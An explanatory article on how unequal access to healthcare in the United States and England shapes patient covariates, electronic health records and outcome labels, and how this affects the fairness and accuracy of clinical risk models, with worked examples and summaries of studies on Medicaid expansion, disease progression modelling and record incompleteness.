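# How Unequal Access to Healthcare Creates Differences Between Patient Groups and Affects the Fairness of Medical Machine Learning

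## Covariates, patient groups and access to care

Clinical risk models estimate how likely a patient is to have, or to develop, a medical condition. Hospitals, insurers and physician groups use them to help decide whom to test, whom to call in for an appointment and who should get extra help with a long illness. Developers build many of these models with machine learning, fitting a statistical model to the records of past patients instead of writing the rules by hand. Those records come from a healthcare system that some people can use far more easily than others. In the United States, Hispanic and Black adults are more likely than White adults to lack insurance or to skip a doctor's visit because of the cost, and adults without citizenship have some of the highest uninsured rates. Researchers who study fairness in medical machine learning want to know whether a model trained on such records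 works as well for these patients as for others and, if not, how much of the gap is due to unequal access.

### How a risk model works

Suppose a hospital wants a model that finds patients with undiagnosed diabetes. Its developers collect the electronic health records (EHRs) of 50,000 past patients. An EHR is the digital record a provider keeps of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests and treatments. From each one, the developers extract covariates, the facts the model will use as input: age, weight, blood pressure, latest blood glucose reading and number of visits in the past year. Together, the covariates are usually written as X.

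The developers also need an outcome label, which is the recorded answer the model learns from. *Building Equitable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Zink, Morriss and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to get this label from insurance claims, in which a patient counts as diabetic if a claim from a set period carries a diagnosis code for diabetes. The label can differ from the patient's true condition, written Y. For example, someone who has diabetes but has not seen a doctor is labelled as not having it.

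Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its scores are as close as possible to the labels. It doesn't use Y directly, because nobody has observed Y for every patient. The finished model takes a new patient's covariates and returns a risk, say 0.23. Staff then need a decision threshold, the score above which they act. They would invite this patient for a blood test if the threshold were 0.20, but not if it were 0.30.

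There are several ways to measure how well the model performs. Imagine 1,000 new patients, of whom 100 have diabetes. The model flags 150 people, including 70 of the 100 with diabetes. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom it flags, is 70%, and the other 30 go home without a test. A lower threshold would catch more of them, but more healthy people would also be tested. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often outcomes occur. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about one in five should turn out to have diabetes. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

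A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If an error halved every score in one patient group, the order of patients within that group would stay the same, and so would the group's AUC. But the scores would be badly calibrated, and at a threshold of 0.20 the testing programme would exclude everyone whose score should have been between 0.20 and 0.40. A developer who compared only the AUC of each group would miss this. Developers also normally have to compute all three measures against the labels, so if the labels leave out the same patients whom the model overlooks, the measured sensitivity is higher than the true sensitivity.

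### Two kinds of difference between groups

A patient group, written A, is a set of patients defined by a characteristic such as race, ethnicity, immigration status or a combination of these. The distribution of covariates, written P(X), is how common each combination of age, weight, glucose and so on is. A covariate disparity is a difference in P(X) between groups. For example, 45% of the patients in one group might have high blood pressure, compared with 30% in another. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, give racial differences in hypertension rates and differences in how much people use healthcare as examples.

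P(Y|X) is the probability of the outcome for patients with given covariates. A conditional difference means that this probability differs between groups. For example, among fifty-year-olds with the same weight and glucose reading, 12% of one group might have diabetes and 18% of another. A single rule for turning covariates into risk will then be wrong for at least one group, however much data the developers collect. Chang and colleagues use the example of heart attacks, whose symptoms can differ between women and men.

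The kind of difference a developer faces depends partly on what the record contains. Suppose diet affects diabetes and two groups eat differently. If the record includes diet, the groups differ in a covariate. If it doesn't, patients from the two groups with identical records have different risks, which is a conditional difference. In their theoretical work, Chang and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that X contains every direct cause of the disease. Hospital records fall far short of that, partly because of poor access to care.

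### Access to care and structural inequity

Access to care is a patient's ability to get timely care, which depends on cost, insurance, distance, time, language and how providers treat the patient. Insurance gets most of the attention because it is easy to count, but an insured patient may still owe a deductible, the amount she must pay before the insurer pays anything. The nearest clinic may be an hour's drive away, or open only during hours when an hourly worker would lose wages by going. A patient who speaks little English may struggle to book a visit or describe a symptom. *Key Data on Health and Health Care by Race and Ethnicity* (2025), from the health policy research organisation KFF, identifies language and citizenship as possible barriers for Asian Americans, who have high rates of insurance.

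Mistrust and discrimination are harder to measure. A patient whose concerns a doctor has dismissed may not come back, and one who does may get worse care. The Institute of Medicine's 2003 report *Unequal Treatment*, cited by Zink and colleagues, found that people of color received lower-quality care than White patients even when access-related factors were equal. A definition of access that covered only whether patients reach a clinic would leave out this difference in quality.

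Structural inequity is an unfair difference between groups produced by laws, institutions and the distribution of resources, beyond individual prejudice. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes, is a good illustration. Each state decides whether to open it to a wider range of poor adults. Cohen and Briones (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, a report on a large federal household survey, found that 9.0% of adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured in 2025 in states that had expanded the programme, against 18.1% in states that had not. Most of the states that have held out are in the South, where, by KFF's count, 59% of the Black population lives. No official needs to hold any opinion about Black patients for the decision to fall on them more heavily. (The states differ in other ways too, such as income, so expansion alone may not account for the whole nine points.)

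Insurance coverage similarly differs by citizenship. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* reports that 31.8% of working-age noncitizens had no insurance in 2024, compared with 8.6% of naturalised citizens and 8.4% of people born in the country. Naturalised citizens have usually lived in the United States for longer than noncitizens, which probably explains part of the gap, but rules about who may enrol in public programmes may well explain much of the rest.

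Differences like these are the reason to treat race and ethnicity as social categories when studying access. Race and ethnicity are associated with where people live, what jobs they hold, which laws apply to them and how others treat them, all of which can change. Being Black or Hispanic does not by itself cause anyone to be uninsured. Chang and colleagues caution readers against taking the social categories in their own group variable as inherent or fixed. The categories are also rough. Federal surveys usually count people of Hispanic origin as Hispanic regardless of race, and "Asian" covers populations with very different incomes and migration histories. A model evaluated on such broad groups can look fair while performing poorly for a smaller population within one of them.

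### Who goes without care

The table combines the 2025 insurance figures from Cohen and Briones with KFF's 2024 figures on care that adults went without, the most recent that KFF breaks down by race and ethnicity.

| Group | Cohen and Briones: uninsured, ages 18–64, 2025 | KFF: did not see a doctor because of cost, adults under 65, 2024 | KFF: no personal healthcare provider, adults under 65, 2024 |
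|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 21.9% | 23% | 36% |
| Black | 11.3% | 16% | 15% |
| White | 8.5% | 12% | 16% |
| Asian | 4.9% | 8% | 19% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | – | 18% | 25% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | – | 19% | 22% |

KFF's latest uninsured rates for American Indian and Alaska Native people and for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders are from 2023 and cover everyone under 65. They were 19% and 13% respectively, compared with 7% for White people. The first results for 2026 suggest that coverage has stopped improving. *Health Insurance Coverage* (Briones and Cohen, 2026), the December edition of the same federal series, reports that 12.6% of all adults aged 18 to 64 were uninsured between February and June, up from 11.6% in 2025, though the rise is within the survey's margin of error.

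The groups rank differently across the table's three measures, although Hispanic adults do worst on all of them. Black adults are about as likely as White adults to have a regular provider, and KFF found them less likely to have gone without a routine checkup in the past year (19% against 26%), but they more often avoid care because of cost. Asian adults have the lowest uninsured rate in the table, but only 33% of those with a mental illness received mental health services in 2024, compared with 58% of White adults. Model builders therefore can't treat "minority patients" as one population with sparse records. A Black patient's record, for example, may include many checkups but lack a specialist visit she couldn't afford.

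Insurance coverage can also rise while care becomes less affordable. The uninsured rate among Hispanic adults fell from 30.1% in 2021 to 21.9% in 2025. RISE's *Commonwealth Fund report finds persistent racial and ethnic health disparities across states*, a news summary of a foundation's state-by-state analysis, reports that over roughly the same years the share of people skipping care because of cost rose from its 2021–2022 low, with some of the steepest increases among Hispanic people. The comparison is loose because the two trends come from different analyses, but it fits the fact that many insured patients still face large bills.

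Estimates of how many Americans go without needed care depend heavily on the question asked. In the 2025 federal survey, *Early Release of Selected Estimates* (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026) counted 6.0% of adults who did not get needed medical care because of cost. KFF's *How Does Cost Affect Access to Health Care?* (2026) used the 2024 round of the same survey but also counted delayed care, mental health care and rationed prescriptions, and reported 17%. In polling for KFF's *Americans’ Challenges with Health Care Costs*, 28% of all adults and 62% of the uninsured said they had skipped or postponed needed care in the past year. Gallup's *Healthcare Costs Force One in Three Americans to Skip Needed Care* (Maese, 2026) put the share at one in three. These figures don't really conflict, since they count different things, but groups can be compared safely only when everyone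 answered the same question.

Countries with universal coverage have fewer barriers to care. The United Kingdom's National Health Service covers everyone who ordinarily lives there and charges nothing for seeing a general practitioner, so Britain has no uninsured rate to break down by ethnicity. Waiting times, travel, language and mistrust remain barriers, and in England some migrants without legal residence have to pay for hospital treatment. Unequal access can therefore still create differences between groups in a British hospital's records, but the price of a visit explains much less of these differences than it does in countries without universal coverage.

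### The claim about covariates

Chang and colleagues study what happens to a model when doctors test one patient group less often than another. They show that the harm to the model depends on whether the groups also differ in their covariates or in their risk given those covariates. Some covariate differences may be physiological, they write, as between children and adults, while "others emerge due to disparities in healthcare access or structural inequality". They name Black and Latinx patients, immigrant communities and Black gender minorities as disadvantaged groups, and conclude that reducing covariate differences requires addressing the inequities behind them.

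The researchers relied on earlier health research for the claim that unequal access to care makes covariates differ between patient groups, and their own experiments do not test it. In the simulation where covariates differ, they drew ten covariates for each simulated patient from bell curves, with different averages for the two groups. Because they built in the gap themselves, the results would have been identical whether they attributed it to biology, poverty or a shortage of clinics. A model's errors on a given set of data also do not depend on why the groups differ, but the reason matters when a hospital or government decides what to do about those errors, because better care could close a gap that comes from missed appointments.

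The claim also combines two causes, access to doctors and the wider distribution of resources, that need separate evidence. KFF stresses that social and economic conditions outside healthcare play a major role in health, and reports that 22% of Black households and 24% of Hispanic households have trouble getting enough food, compared with 12% of White households. Poor diet can raise blood glucose even in a person who sees a doctor every month. Equal access to care would therefore leave some covariate disparities in place, and how many must be measured separately for each condition.

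### Where access enters a model

A 52-year-old woman with undiagnosed diabetes might put off seeing a doctor for three years because of the cost. Meanwhile, high blood glucose would keep damaging her kidneys, eyes and blood vessels, and when she had a blood test, her results would be worse than if she had been treated early. Maese reports that nearly one in four Americans told Gallup that delayed care had worsened a health problem, although the patients judged the cause themselves.

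The delay also affects her record. For three years it gains no glucose, blood pressure or weight readings, and it comes to resemble the record of a healthy woman who had no reason to visit. Because no doctor has entered a diabetes code, a developer who uses her record as training data will give her an outcome label of no diabetes. Zink and colleagues point out that a model trained this way predicts whether a condition appears on a claim, not whether the patient has it. Waiting has made her sicker, but the gaps in her record and the negative label both lead the model to rate patients like her as low risk.

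## How delayed and infrequent care changes patients' health

Poor access changes the true values of covariates as well as the recorded ones, because doctors find disease later, treat it less and monitor it less often.

High blood pressure, for example, usually has no symptoms, so people learn they have it only when someone measures it. The drugs are cheap, but a doctor has to prescribe them, repeat the measurement after some weeks and often raise the dose or add a second drug. A patient who can afford the first visit but not the next two may stay at 155/95 for years, while the pressure thickens her heart muscle and strains her kidneys.

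### What happens when coverage expands

The expansion of Medicaid let researchers test whether better access to care improves patients' blood pressure and blood glucose. *Association of Medicaid Expansion With 5-Year Changes in Hypertension and Diabetes Outcomes* (Cole, Kim and colleagues, 2021) covered 946 health centers that treat low-income patients regardless of ability to pay, and compared changes at centers in expansion states with changes elsewhere. By the fifth year, the share of patients with hypertension whose blood pressure was under control had risen in expansion states, relative to other states, by 3.4 percentage points among Black patients and 3.0 points among Hispanic patients. Control of blood glucose in diabetes improved by similar amounts in both groups. Most of the blood pressure benefit for Black patients came from avoiding a decline. Before adjustment, the share with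 controlled blood pressure stayed near 58% in expansion states and fell from 57% to 54% elsewhere. Because the data describe health centers rather than individual patients, a change in who attended could explain some of the result.

A randomized experiment in Oregon, which allocated Medicaid places by lottery, had less encouraging results. Coverage improved mental health but had no significant effect on average blood pressure, according to *The High-benefit Approach*. A later analysis found a subgroup whose blood pressure did fall. Timing may partly explain the difference from Cole's health center study. The Oregon researchers took their measurements about two years after the lottery, while the gains in Cole's study became statistically significant only in the third year for Black patients and the fourth for Hispanic patients.

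Evidence on cancer is similarly mixed. Benavidez, Self and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Medicaid Enrollment Timing on Tumor Stage at Diagnosis and Survival*, studied Americans under 65 who were diagnosed with cancer between 2006 and 2013. Colorectal cancer patients who joined Medicaid at or after diagnosis had 3.8 times the odds of late-stage disease compared with patients outside the programme, while those who had joined earlier had 1.4 times the odds. Going without coverage could well delay a diagnosis, but advanced cancer can also make people lose their jobs and so qualify for Medicaid, which would produce the same pattern. *Statewide Medicaid Expansion and Survival in Resectable Non–Small Cell Lung Cancer* reports no significant shift towards early-stage diagnosis after states expanded the programme. However, *Racial and ethnic differences in bladder cancer diagnosis, treatment, and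 specialty care* cites a comparison by Kotha and colleagues in which differences in stage at diagnosis were smaller for African American patients in a health system with equal access.

### Harm that begins before any care

Groups also differ in health for reasons that have little to do with medical care. *The continuum of prevention and heart failure in cardiovascular medicine*, a joint statement by two American cardiology societies, lists air pollution, arsenic and lead among the exposures that damage the heart. It reports that environmental risks are highest in redlined districts, neighbourhoods that lenders once marked as too risky for mortgages, often because Black people lived there. Lead can weaken a person's heart before they have any reason to see a cardiologist. With better access to care, doctors might find the damage sooner and slow it, but they could not undo the years of exposure.

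Insurance alone would close only part of the gap between patient groups. NBER's *Medicaid's Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* (2025) summarises a study of 37.5 million people by Angela Wyse and Bruce Meyer. They estimate that enrolling in Medicaid cut the typical new member's risk of death by 21%, but that enrolling every uninsured American would remove only 5 to 20% of the difference in mortality between the richest and poorest fifths of the population. *Mediation Analysis to Investigate Differences in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Stage*, which studied patients in Louisiana, attributes about 6% of the racial difference in stage at diagnosis to insurance and about 19% to environmental factors, with an uncertainty range of 7 to 54% for the environmental share. Access covers more than insurance, so these figures probably understate what better access could do.

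The two causes are also hard to separate in a single patient. Untreated high blood pressure is a common cause of heart failure, so poor access can cause a new disease as well as delay the diagnosis of an existing one. When a patient first comes to a hospital with heart failure, doctors can measure how sick she is, but they can't tell from her test results how much of the damage came from missed appointments and how much from polluted air.

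### A model of disease progression

Doctors infer the severity of a chronic disease from test results, symptoms and the patient's history because they can't measure it directly. *Learning Disease Progression Models That Capture Health Disparities* (Chiang, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2024) introduces a statistical model that infers severity in a similar way. The model lets patient groups differ in how sick they are at their first visit, how quickly they get worse afterwards and how often they see a doctor when equally sick.

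The first equation describes the course of the disease:

Z_t = Z_0 + R·t

Z_t is severity at time t, Z_0 is severity at the first visit, and R is the rate of progression. A patient who starts at 0.5 and worsens by 0.1 a year reaches 0.8 after three years. Severity has no natural unit, so the researchers choose a reference group and set its average severity at the first visit to 0 and its standard deviation (how widely patients are spread around the average) to 1. Every other group has its own average and spread for Z_0, and every group, including the reference group, has its own for R.

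The second equation connects severity to what a doctor records:

X_t = F·Z_t + b + noise

X_t is the set of measurements at a visit, b is their typical values at a severity of zero, and F is how much each one changes when severity rises by one unit. The noise covers measurement error and the body's day-to-day fluctuations. Two patients with the same severity can therefore have different blood pressures, and one patient's blood pressure can change from week to week while her disease stays the same.

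The third equation gives the visit rate, λ_t:

log λ_t = β_0 + β_Z·Z_t + β_A

β_0 sets the baseline visit rate, and β_Z is how strongly severity affects it. Sicker patients usually see doctors more often, so β_Z is positive. β_A raises or lowers the rate for a whole group. If β_A is −0.11, patients in that group make about 90% as many visits as equally sick patients in the reference group, because e^(−0.11) is about 0.90.

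### How leaving out group differences hides severity

Suppose two groups of the same size have average severities of 0 and 0.8 at the first visit. A patient from the second group has a test result that indicates a severity of 1.0. Because the test is noisy, the best estimate of her severity lies between her result and her group's average. If the two count equally, the estimate is 0.9. A model that pools everyone would use the overall average of 0.4 instead and estimate 0.7. It would also estimate 0.7 for a patient from the first group with the same result, whose best estimate is 0.5.

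Differences in how quickly disease progresses cause a similar error. A model that uses one average rate for everyone predicts too little decline in the group that worsens faster. When a later test is ambiguous, the model's estimate is biased towards that milder course.

How often patients visit is evidence of how sick they are. If moderately sick patients in a well-served group come in four times a year and equally sick patients in an underserved group come in three times, a model that applies one rule to both groups treats the missing visit as a sign of milder illness. Chiang and colleagues give the example of an emergency patient with ambiguous symptoms who has travelled three hours to the hospital. A doctor who knows about the journey might reasonably suspect that something serious is wrong.

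The researchers prove that leaving out any one of these differences leads to underestimates for the underserved group and overestimates for the other. The proof extends to several differences at once if they all disadvantage the same group. If one group arrives later but then visits more often, the errors can partly cancel out.

They also tested the effect on simulated patients whose true severity they knew. The table gives the average error, on the same scale as Z.

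| Model | Error for the underserved group | Error for the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Without differences in initial severity | −0.89 | +1.02 |
| Without differences in progression rate | −0.04 | +0.20 |
| Without differences in visit frequency | −0.37 | +0.33 |

The error of −0.04 is small, probably because repeated measurements reveal much of a patient's rate of decline regardless of the model's assumptions. The other two errors are large partly because the simulated groups differed so much. The researchers drew the differences at random from distributions so wide that half of all pairs of groups would differ by more than 2.7 standard deviations in average initial severity. The largest such gap they report among real patients is 0.27. They also generated the simulated patients from the model's own equations, so the experiment confirms the direction of the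 error but provides little evidence of its size in a hospital.

### Heart failure patients in New York

Chiang and colleagues then fitted the model to the records of 2,942 patients with heart failure at NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system. All had the form of the disease with a low ejection fraction, which is the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The measurements were ejection fraction, blood pressure, heart rate and BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain. White patients were the reference group.

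At the first visit, average severity was 0.22 higher for Black patients than for White patients, and 0.27 higher for Asian patients than for White patients. Across all patients, severity rose by an average of 0.62 over 8.5 years, the longest follow-up for any patient. The researchers calculated that, at that pace, Black patients made their first visit 3.0 years later in the disease than White patients, and Asian patients 3.8 years later. Black patients also made 10% fewer visits than White patients at the same severity.

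When the researchers marked the quarter of visits with the highest estimated severity as high-risk, the model that ignored group differences was less likely to include visits by Black and Hispanic patients than the model that accounted for them. A hospital that used the ranking that ignored group differences to offer extra help would miss some of the patients who had arrived late.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

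The three-year delay is inferred from the model rather than observed. Because average severity in the model rises by only about 0.07 a year, a modest gap in severity converts to a long delay. The conversion also assumes that everyone's disease progresses at the same pace before the first visit. If pollution or poor diet made Black patients' hearts deteriorate faster during that time, these patients could arrive sicker without having waited longer.

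The first visit in the data may not be a patient's first visit to a doctor, either. The records come from one of the system's main sites and begin in 2012, so they leave out earlier care and care at other hospitals. The researchers included only patients who lived in the New York area and had at least two heart measurements six months or more apart. This rule helped them find people who got most of their heart care there, but it also removed anyone who came once and couldn't return. The true differences in access may therefore be larger than the estimates, and they may vary between cities.

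The model also assumes that heart failure progresses at a constant rate, which is only a rough description of these patients. The disease often worsens in sudden episodes, and drugs can restore some of the heart's pumping ability. When the researchers used three years of data to predict later measurements, the model's average error was 21%, compared with 18% for repeating the patient's last result. Prediction wasn't the model's main purpose, though, and it was more accurate than both straight lines and curves fitted separately to each patient.

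The most important assumption is that a given severity produces the same symptoms and test results in every group. Chiang and colleagues show that the model could not be identified without it, because different sets of parameters would fit the data equally well. In the second equation, a group's average measurements at the first visit are b plus F times its average severity. If b could vary by group, lowering a group's average severity by 0.2 and raising its b by 0.2 times F would give exactly the same predicted measurements. Data from more patients would not help, because a sicker group would still look the same as one with higher readings at the same severity.

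There are two reasons to doubt the assumption. Some patients had a test for NT-proBNP, a related substance, and the researchers converted it to BNP with the same factor for everyone. In *Differences in natriuretic peptide response in self-identified white and black individuals*, exercise raised NT-proBNP by 23% in White participants and 11% in Black participants, while BNP rose by about 60% in both. If heart failure has a similar effect, the conversion would make some Black patients look less sick than they are. Unequal treatment could have the opposite effect. Heart failure drugs lower blood pressure and heart rate, so a group that gets fewer of them could have different readings at the same underlying severity, which the model would count as a difference in disease.

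*Joint Modeling of Longitudinal EHR Data with Shared Random Effects* (2026) covers 206,013 volunteers in All of Us, an American research programme. With neighbourhood income held constant, Black participants had outpatient visit rates 11 to 20% higher than White participants, and Hispanic participants had rates 7 to 20% lower than non-Hispanic participants. The analysis accounted for whether people had a chronic disease or cancer, but not for how severe it was, and it counted visits of every kind. A sicker group can make more visits overall and still make fewer than it needs, so this result is compatible with the earlier finding on visits. It is therefore risky to assume that a group with many visits has good access.

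### Late diagnosis in England

Lawson, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Health inequalities and trends in heart failure diagnosis in primary care*, examined 412,173 new diagnoses of heart failure in England between 2000 and 2021. They searched five years of each patient's general practice records for an early sign, such as breathlessness, swollen ankles or a prescription for a loop diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid), and counted the months from the sign's recorded date to the diagnosis. Among patients with such a sign who were diagnosed between 2015 and 2019, the median wait was 35 months.

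Delays were longer in poor areas, even though seeing a general practitioner is free. Among patients taking loop diuretics, the median time from first prescription to diagnosis was 24 months in the most deprived fifth of neighbourhoods and 16 months in the most affluent. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the researchers found that patients with early signs in the most deprived areas had 29% higher odds of being diagnosed during an emergency admission. Breathlessness has many causes, so some of the early signs may have been unrelated to the heart.

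The differences between ethnic groups were less consistent. South Asian and Black patients were less likely than White patients to have the recommended blood test or heart scan, and South Asian patients were more likely to be diagnosed in hospital. The differences in testing were no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for variation between general practices, which suggests that much of the gap depends on where patients are registered. Doctors had recorded an early sign for 67% of White patients, 62% of South Asian patients and 60% of Black patients. The study could not measure delays for patients whose symptoms were never recorded, so it may miss some of the longest waits.

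Late diagnosis was also associated with a higher risk of death. After adjustment, patients who learned of their heart failure during an emergency admission were 2.6 times as likely to die at any given point in the following year as those who learned of it elsewhere. Many of them were probably sicker when diagnosed, so the difference can't be attributed to delay alone. The difference was much smaller when patients were compared by how long they had waited. Those diagnosed more than six months after their first loop diuretic had a 15% higher risk than those diagnosed sooner. This second comparison included only patients who had already seen a doctor and received a drug.

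## How poor access leaves medical records incomplete

A risk model can use a patient's blood pressure only if the patient reaches a clinic, someone there takes the reading and enters it in a form that software can use, and the clinic shares its records with the model's developers. Most developers also look back over a fixed period, often one or two years, so the visit must fall within it. The true covariates, or true X, are the facts about the patient, and the recorded covariates, or recorded X, are the part of those facts that the developers receive.

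Small shortfalls at each step multiply. If a patient with high blood pressure has a 90% chance of getting through each of four steps, her diagnosis has a 66% chance of reaching the model. With an 85% chance at each step, that falls to 52%.

### Where information gets lost

When a patient misses a visit, her medical record lacks everything a doctor would have measured or asked about that day. Besides test results, it may not include family history she would have mentioned, such as her mother's breast cancer.

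Other information is missing from one provider's record because a different provider holds it. A woman who loses the insurance that came with her job may leave her private practice, use an emergency department for a while and then register at a community clinic. Each of the three keeps its own record. *Bias in medical AI* reports that patients of low socioeconomic status (a combination of income, education and wealth) are more likely to get care at several institutions, which may use different record systems. The paper also reports that these patients get fewer diagnostic tests for some chronic diseases, so their records can lack test results even if they kept every appointment.

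A record can also contain the right kinds of data but too little of each. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) uses a framework that distinguishes four aspects of completeness: whether an item appears at all, how many kinds of data the record covers, how often new entries are added, and how well the whole record supports a prediction. A patient who sees a doctor once a year may have a complete list of diagnoses but only one blood pressure reading, so a model can't detect whether her blood pressure is rising.

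Some gaps in medical records have little to do with access. Gurupur and colleagues cite Belgian hospitals that often left out height and weight, and German surgical departments whose laboratory and operation notes were still incomplete after the switch to electronic records. Careless record-keeping makes a model less accurate for everyone, but unfair only if some groups' records are affected more than others'.

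### Why the reason for a gap matters

Statisticians classify missing data by what determines whether a value is missing. Let M equal 1 when a value is missing, O be the rest of the record, and U be the missing value itself.

If a laboratory drops a tray of blood samples, the loss has nothing to do with the patients:

P(M | O, U) = P(M)

Values that are missing because a sample broke are "missing completely at random". The developers have less data, but the remaining patients still represent the ones whose samples broke.

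Now suppose a clinic tests everyone over 45 for diabetes and only half of its younger patients, whom it picks by lot. Whether a result is missing depends on age, which is in the record:

P(M | O, U) = P(M | O)

When the chance that a test result is missing depends only on a patient's recorded age, the result is called "missing at random", a confusing term because the gaps follow a clear pattern. Developers can estimate the missing values from the results of tested patients of the same age.

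Values are "missing not at random" when the gap still depends on the missing value after everything in the record has been taken into account:

P(M | O, U) ≠ P(M | O)

Poor access often causes data to be missing not at random. People who can't afford a visit may have higher blood glucose and fewer tests, but their records don't show that they couldn't afford it. If developers estimate their glucose from tested patients with similar records, the estimates will be too low. A hospital may record whether patients have insurance, but it rarely has information about their deductibles, bus journeys or mistrust of doctors. If the records included a good measure of these barriers, the same data could be missing at random.

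### Filling the gaps with normal values

Many models can't run with missing values, so developers have to fill them in. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) describes a common approach, entering a normal value on the assumption that a doctor who did not order a test expected a normal result. The paper also cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 risk prediction tools built on EHRs did not account for missing data.

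In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 900 have a measured glucose of 95 mg/dL, which is healthy, and 100 have not been tested. Over the next few years, 2% of the tested patients and 20% of the untested ones develop diabetes. If a model's developers enter 95 for everyone without a result, all 1,000 patients appear in the training data with a glucose of 95. Because 38 of them develop diabetes, the model learns a risk of 3.8%, which is nearly twice the true risk for tested patients and less than a fifth of the true risk for untested ones.

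It is sometimes reasonable to assume that a missing test result would have been normal. A doctor who sees a patient five times in a year and never orders a glucose test probably has no reason to worry about the patient's blood sugar. But if the patient never saw a doctor, the missing result is not evidence that their blood sugar is normal. A model that also uses the number of visits can partly tell these patients apart, but it still can't distinguish a healthy person who stayed at home from a sick person who couldn't get an appointment.

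Diagnoses cause a less visible version of the problem. A missing laboratory result leaves a blank that developers can find and count. Doctors rarely enter a code to say that a patient does not have hypertension, so developers usually give a patient 1 if the code is there and 0 if it isn't. The 0 covers people whom a doctor examined and found healthy, people whose diagnosis is in another hospital's records, and people whom nobody examined. (The same rule causes separate trouble when developers use a diagnosis or test as the outcome label.)

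### An example with high blood pressure

Suppose hypertension affects 40% of patients in each of two groups of 1,000. The records miss 41% of cases in the group with good access to care and 47% in the group with poor access.

| Per 1,000 patients | Good access | Poor access |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 400 | 400 |
| Have hypertension, and the record shows it | 236 | 212 |
| Have hypertension, but the record does not show it | 164 | 188 |
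| No recorded hypertension, including healthy patients | 764 | 788 |
| Share of patients with no recorded hypertension who have it | 21.5% | 23.9% |

Suppose that over some period 10% of people with hypertension and 4% of people without it have a stroke, whichever group they belong to. P(Y | true X) is then the same in both groups. Among patients with no recorded hypertension, however, the stroke risk is a mixture of the two:

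Good access: 0.215 × 10% + 0.785 × 4% = 5.3%

Poor access: 0.239 × 10% + 0.761 × 4% = 5.4%

The groups now differ in P(Y | recorded X) entirely because of the records. Hypertension also appears less common in the poorly served group (21.2% versus 23.6%), so that group looks healthier.

A difference of 0.1 percentage points in risk has almost no effect on calibration, but the effect on sensitivity is larger. Each group has 64 strokes, 40 among people with hypertension and 24 among the rest. If a hospital acts on scores above 8%, it will flag only patients with recorded hypertension and catch 37% of the strokes in the first group and 33% in the second. With complete records it would catch 62.5% in both. Most of the lost sensitivity is therefore common to both groups, and unequal access adds a smaller loss in the second.

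The example assumes that unrecorded hypertension is as dangerous as recorded hypertension. It is probably more dangerous, because doctors can't treat a condition they don't know about, and that would widen the gap between the groups. Other entries in the record might narrow the gap, since a prescription for a blood pressure drug, for instance, can indicate hypertension that nobody coded.

### What patients report and what their records show

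The example uses real miss rates from *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (Zink, Luan and Chen, 2024), a study of 134,513 volunteers in the American research programme All of Us. Earlier studies of access and model performance mostly used race or insurance as a stand-in for access. All of Us asks participants directly whether they had trouble affording care or put it off in the past year, and many also share their EHRs.

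The researchers classed 43% of participants as having cost-constrained care and 35% as having delayed care. These groups overlap heavily, since 69% of the people who had delayed care also had trouble affording it. The other 46% of participants had neither problem and formed the standard care group. Half of White participants had standard care, compared with 39% of Black and 33% of Hispanic participants.

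Participants had also filled in a health history survey covering 37 conditions. For each condition, the researchers calculated the share of people reporting it who had no matching diagnosis in the EHR. This share was significantly higher in the low-access groups for 29 of the 37 conditions. For example, among people who reported depression, 64% of those with low access had no matching diagnosis, compared with 60% of those with standard care. On average, low-access participants had 2.0 reported conditions missing from the EHR, compared with 1.7 for participants with standard care.

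Incomplete records can hide a real difference in health between groups. After adjustment for age, 27.2% of participants with standard care reported hypertension, compared with 32.5% of those with cost-constrained care. If 41% of the cases in the first group and 47% in the second were missing from the records, a true difference of about five percentage points would shrink to about one. This calculation is rough because the 47% covers both low-access groups and is not adjusted for age.

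Access had a consistent but modest effect on the records. In a regression that controlled for the condition and what the participant reported, low access was associated with a 1% lower chance that the EHR contained the diagnosis, and a 2% lower chance when the researchers used only the previous year of records, as many prediction models do.

Zink and colleagues treated participants' own reports as the truth, which they acknowledge is a limitation. People misremember diagnoses, and some reported conditions may have ended long before the records began. Patients also can report only the conditions that someone has told them about. A person with diabetes who has never had a blood test will have no diagnosis in the survey or the EHR, so her record will count as correct. If undiagnosed disease is more common among people with poor access, the study understates the difference between the groups.

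### Care outside the network

Even among participants with standard care, records missed 41% of reported hypertension, so trouble getting care can't be the main reason for the gaps. Many gaps probably occur because people receive care from more than one organisation. All of Us usually gets a participant's EHR from the healthcare organisation through which they enrolled, and that organisation may have few records of care received elsewhere.

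*Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program* (Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) compared the EHRs of 246,128 participants with their insurance claims from 2011 to 2021. It found that 59% of the diagnoses, procedures and drugs fell in months when only one source had any records. The claims contained 39.6 million procedure codes, more than twice the 17.4 million in the EHRs, although the EHRs contained more drug codes. Claims are a weaker check on whether EHRs are complete for people with the worst access, because visits that patients pay for themselves usually produce no claim.

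In *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured split care for each patient in a study of Florida adults on Medicaid. They divided the number of outpatient visits in a patient's EHR by the number in the insurance claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two results. If the EHR contains two of a patient's ten outpatient visits and one of her two hospital stays, her score is (20% + 50%) / 2 = 35%. For a patient with no hospital stays, the score is the outpatient share alone.

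The average score was 20%. In a second network, of commercially insured patients in Louisiana, it was 31%. The researchers left out anyone whose EHR or claims showed no encounters during the year, so the average across all patients may be lower.

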